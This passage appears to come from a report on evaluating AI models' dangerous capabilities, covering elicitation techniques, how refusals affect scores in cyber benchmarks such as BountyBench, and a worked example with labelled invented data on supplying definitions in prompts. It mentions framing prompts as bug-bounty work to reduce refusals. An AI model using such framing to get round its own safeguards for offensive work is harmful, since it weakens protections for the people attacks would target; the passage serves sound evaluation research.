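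In its checklist, the institute tells researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test answers from leaking into the prompt or training data, and record failed attempts as well as successful ones. They should also correct obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. The institute cites research in which such improvements raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

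The institute's summary lists techniques such as prompting the model to think strategically, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. These give the model more ways to use the abilities it already has, but none deliberately explains a concept to it. A condition that supplies definitions would be easy to add, and would be especially useful if compared with matched filler text and with definitions the model wrote itself.

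Such a condition would suit the institute's approach, which distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their available computing power, and their expertise in writing prompts and judging answers. An evaluator could represent a novice with the plain question, a better-informed user with a question that names the concept, and a specialist with one that explains it in full. Reporting these scores separately, rather than as a single average, would show how much help each kind of attacker could get.

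### Refusals and other safeguards

A model's safeguards can also lower its score. In BountyBench, o3 refused in 14.1 per cent of cases in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but in only 0.37 per cent in the researchers' own agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex's built-in instructions, which require safe behaviour, caused the difference. All the agents' prompts described the work as a cybersecurity expert's search for bug bounties, a framing that earlier research had found to reduce refusals.

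o3 refused less often in the custom agent than in Codex CLI but also scored lower, so an evaluator who looked only at refusal rates would have chosen the weaker setup. With no information, o3 found 12.5 per cent of the flaws when running in Codex CLI and none in the custom agent. It also did better in Codex CLI when given the full report. Some difference between the two agents, perhaps their tools, evidently affected the scores more than the refusals did.

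A score that includes refusals can help judge a product with its safeguards in place, but it can't support an inability argument, which assumes that the safeguards are gone. To support that argument, developers can test versions without refusal training, as Anthropic did in its biology evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Defining a dangerous concept in the prompt may make a request look more professional and reduce refusals, or make its purpose more obvious and increase them. If the safeguards stay on, the measured effect of adding a definition combines this change in refusals with any change in what the model can do.

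### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a model 200 tasks that involve finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Trained technicians solve 50 per cent of them, so the developer applies strict safeguards to any model that scores 50 per cent or more. It does further testing if a model scores at least 40 but less than 50 per cent, and allows release with ordinary safeguards if a model scores below 40 per cent. The model in this example has no refusal training, so refusals do not affect its score.

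| Condition (invented data) | Correct answers | Score (%) | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definitions | 68 of 200 | 34 | Ordinary safeguards |
| Matched filler | 70 of 200 | 35 | Ordinary safeguards |
| Self-written definitions | 96 of 200 | 48 | Further testing |
| Textbook definitions | 112 of 200 | 56 | Strict safeguards |
| Textbook definitions, without the 40 tasks they answer outright | 76 of 160 | 47.5 | Further testing |

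The textbook definitions raise the score from 34 to 56, and the filler result shows that the extra length accounts for little of this. The 22-point increase is more than twice the developer's 10-point margin, so the plain score seems comfortably low at 44 with the margin added only if the definitions are left out. With 200 tasks, a rough 95 per cent range for the score of 56 is 49 to 63, so the true figure could be just below the threshold. The result still doesn't support the inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold.

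When the model writes the definitions itself, it recovers 14 of the 22 points. A user who has never read the textbook could therefore get most of the benefit by first asking the model to define the relevant terms.

The last row is a check on whether the textbook supplied the answers. For 40 of the tasks, the textbook's definition states what the mistake is, so anyone with the book could solve them without the model. These tasks are therefore little evidence of what the model adds. On the other 160 tasks, the score rises from 35 per cent without definitions to 47.5 per cent with them. This gain of 12.5 points is still larger than the margin, but the case for strict safeguards is weaker than it appeared from the score of 56. The developer should test further, for example with more tasks and with fine-tuning.

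### Would someone who needs the definition gain anything?

One sensible objection to counting scores obtained with definitions is that people who know a concept well enough to explain it to the model may not need the model, while those who don't won't write the prompt that brings the ability out. On this view, the plain prompt is the realistic test of what a novice could do, and adding a definition creates a danger that few real users would.

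Text spreads easily, which weakens the objection. A specialist has to write a good explanation only once, and novices can copy it without understanding it. Many explanations are already public, including the list of weakness classes and the descriptions that Fang and colleagues used. The agent that looked up a flaw from the number in its title found the text without a person's help. When definitions written by the model itself work, a novice can simply ask the model for one.

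Experts may gain as well, because a model can lower the cost of work they can already do. Fang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their agent cost $8.80 per successful attack, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. These figures are rough, but a saving like this might lead an expert to use a model that knows no more than they do. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart argue that well-resourced attackers may prefer to act without a model unless it offers them new abilities, lower costs or attacks on a larger scale.

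The objection is much stronger when the explanation contains facts that nobody outside the test has. An evaluator who writes a hint from the answer key is measuring how the model performs with help that no attacker could give it. If nobody has discovered a flaw, attackers have no description to put in the prompt, so the score without a description is the relevant one. If a flaw is public but many organisations haven't patched it yet, the score with the description is more realistic. CyberGym's level 3 represents attackers who study a published patch to work out what it fixed. A model that scores low at level 0 and high at level 3 may therefore pose little danger to software whose flaws are still unknown, but a serious danger to organisations that are slow to install patches.
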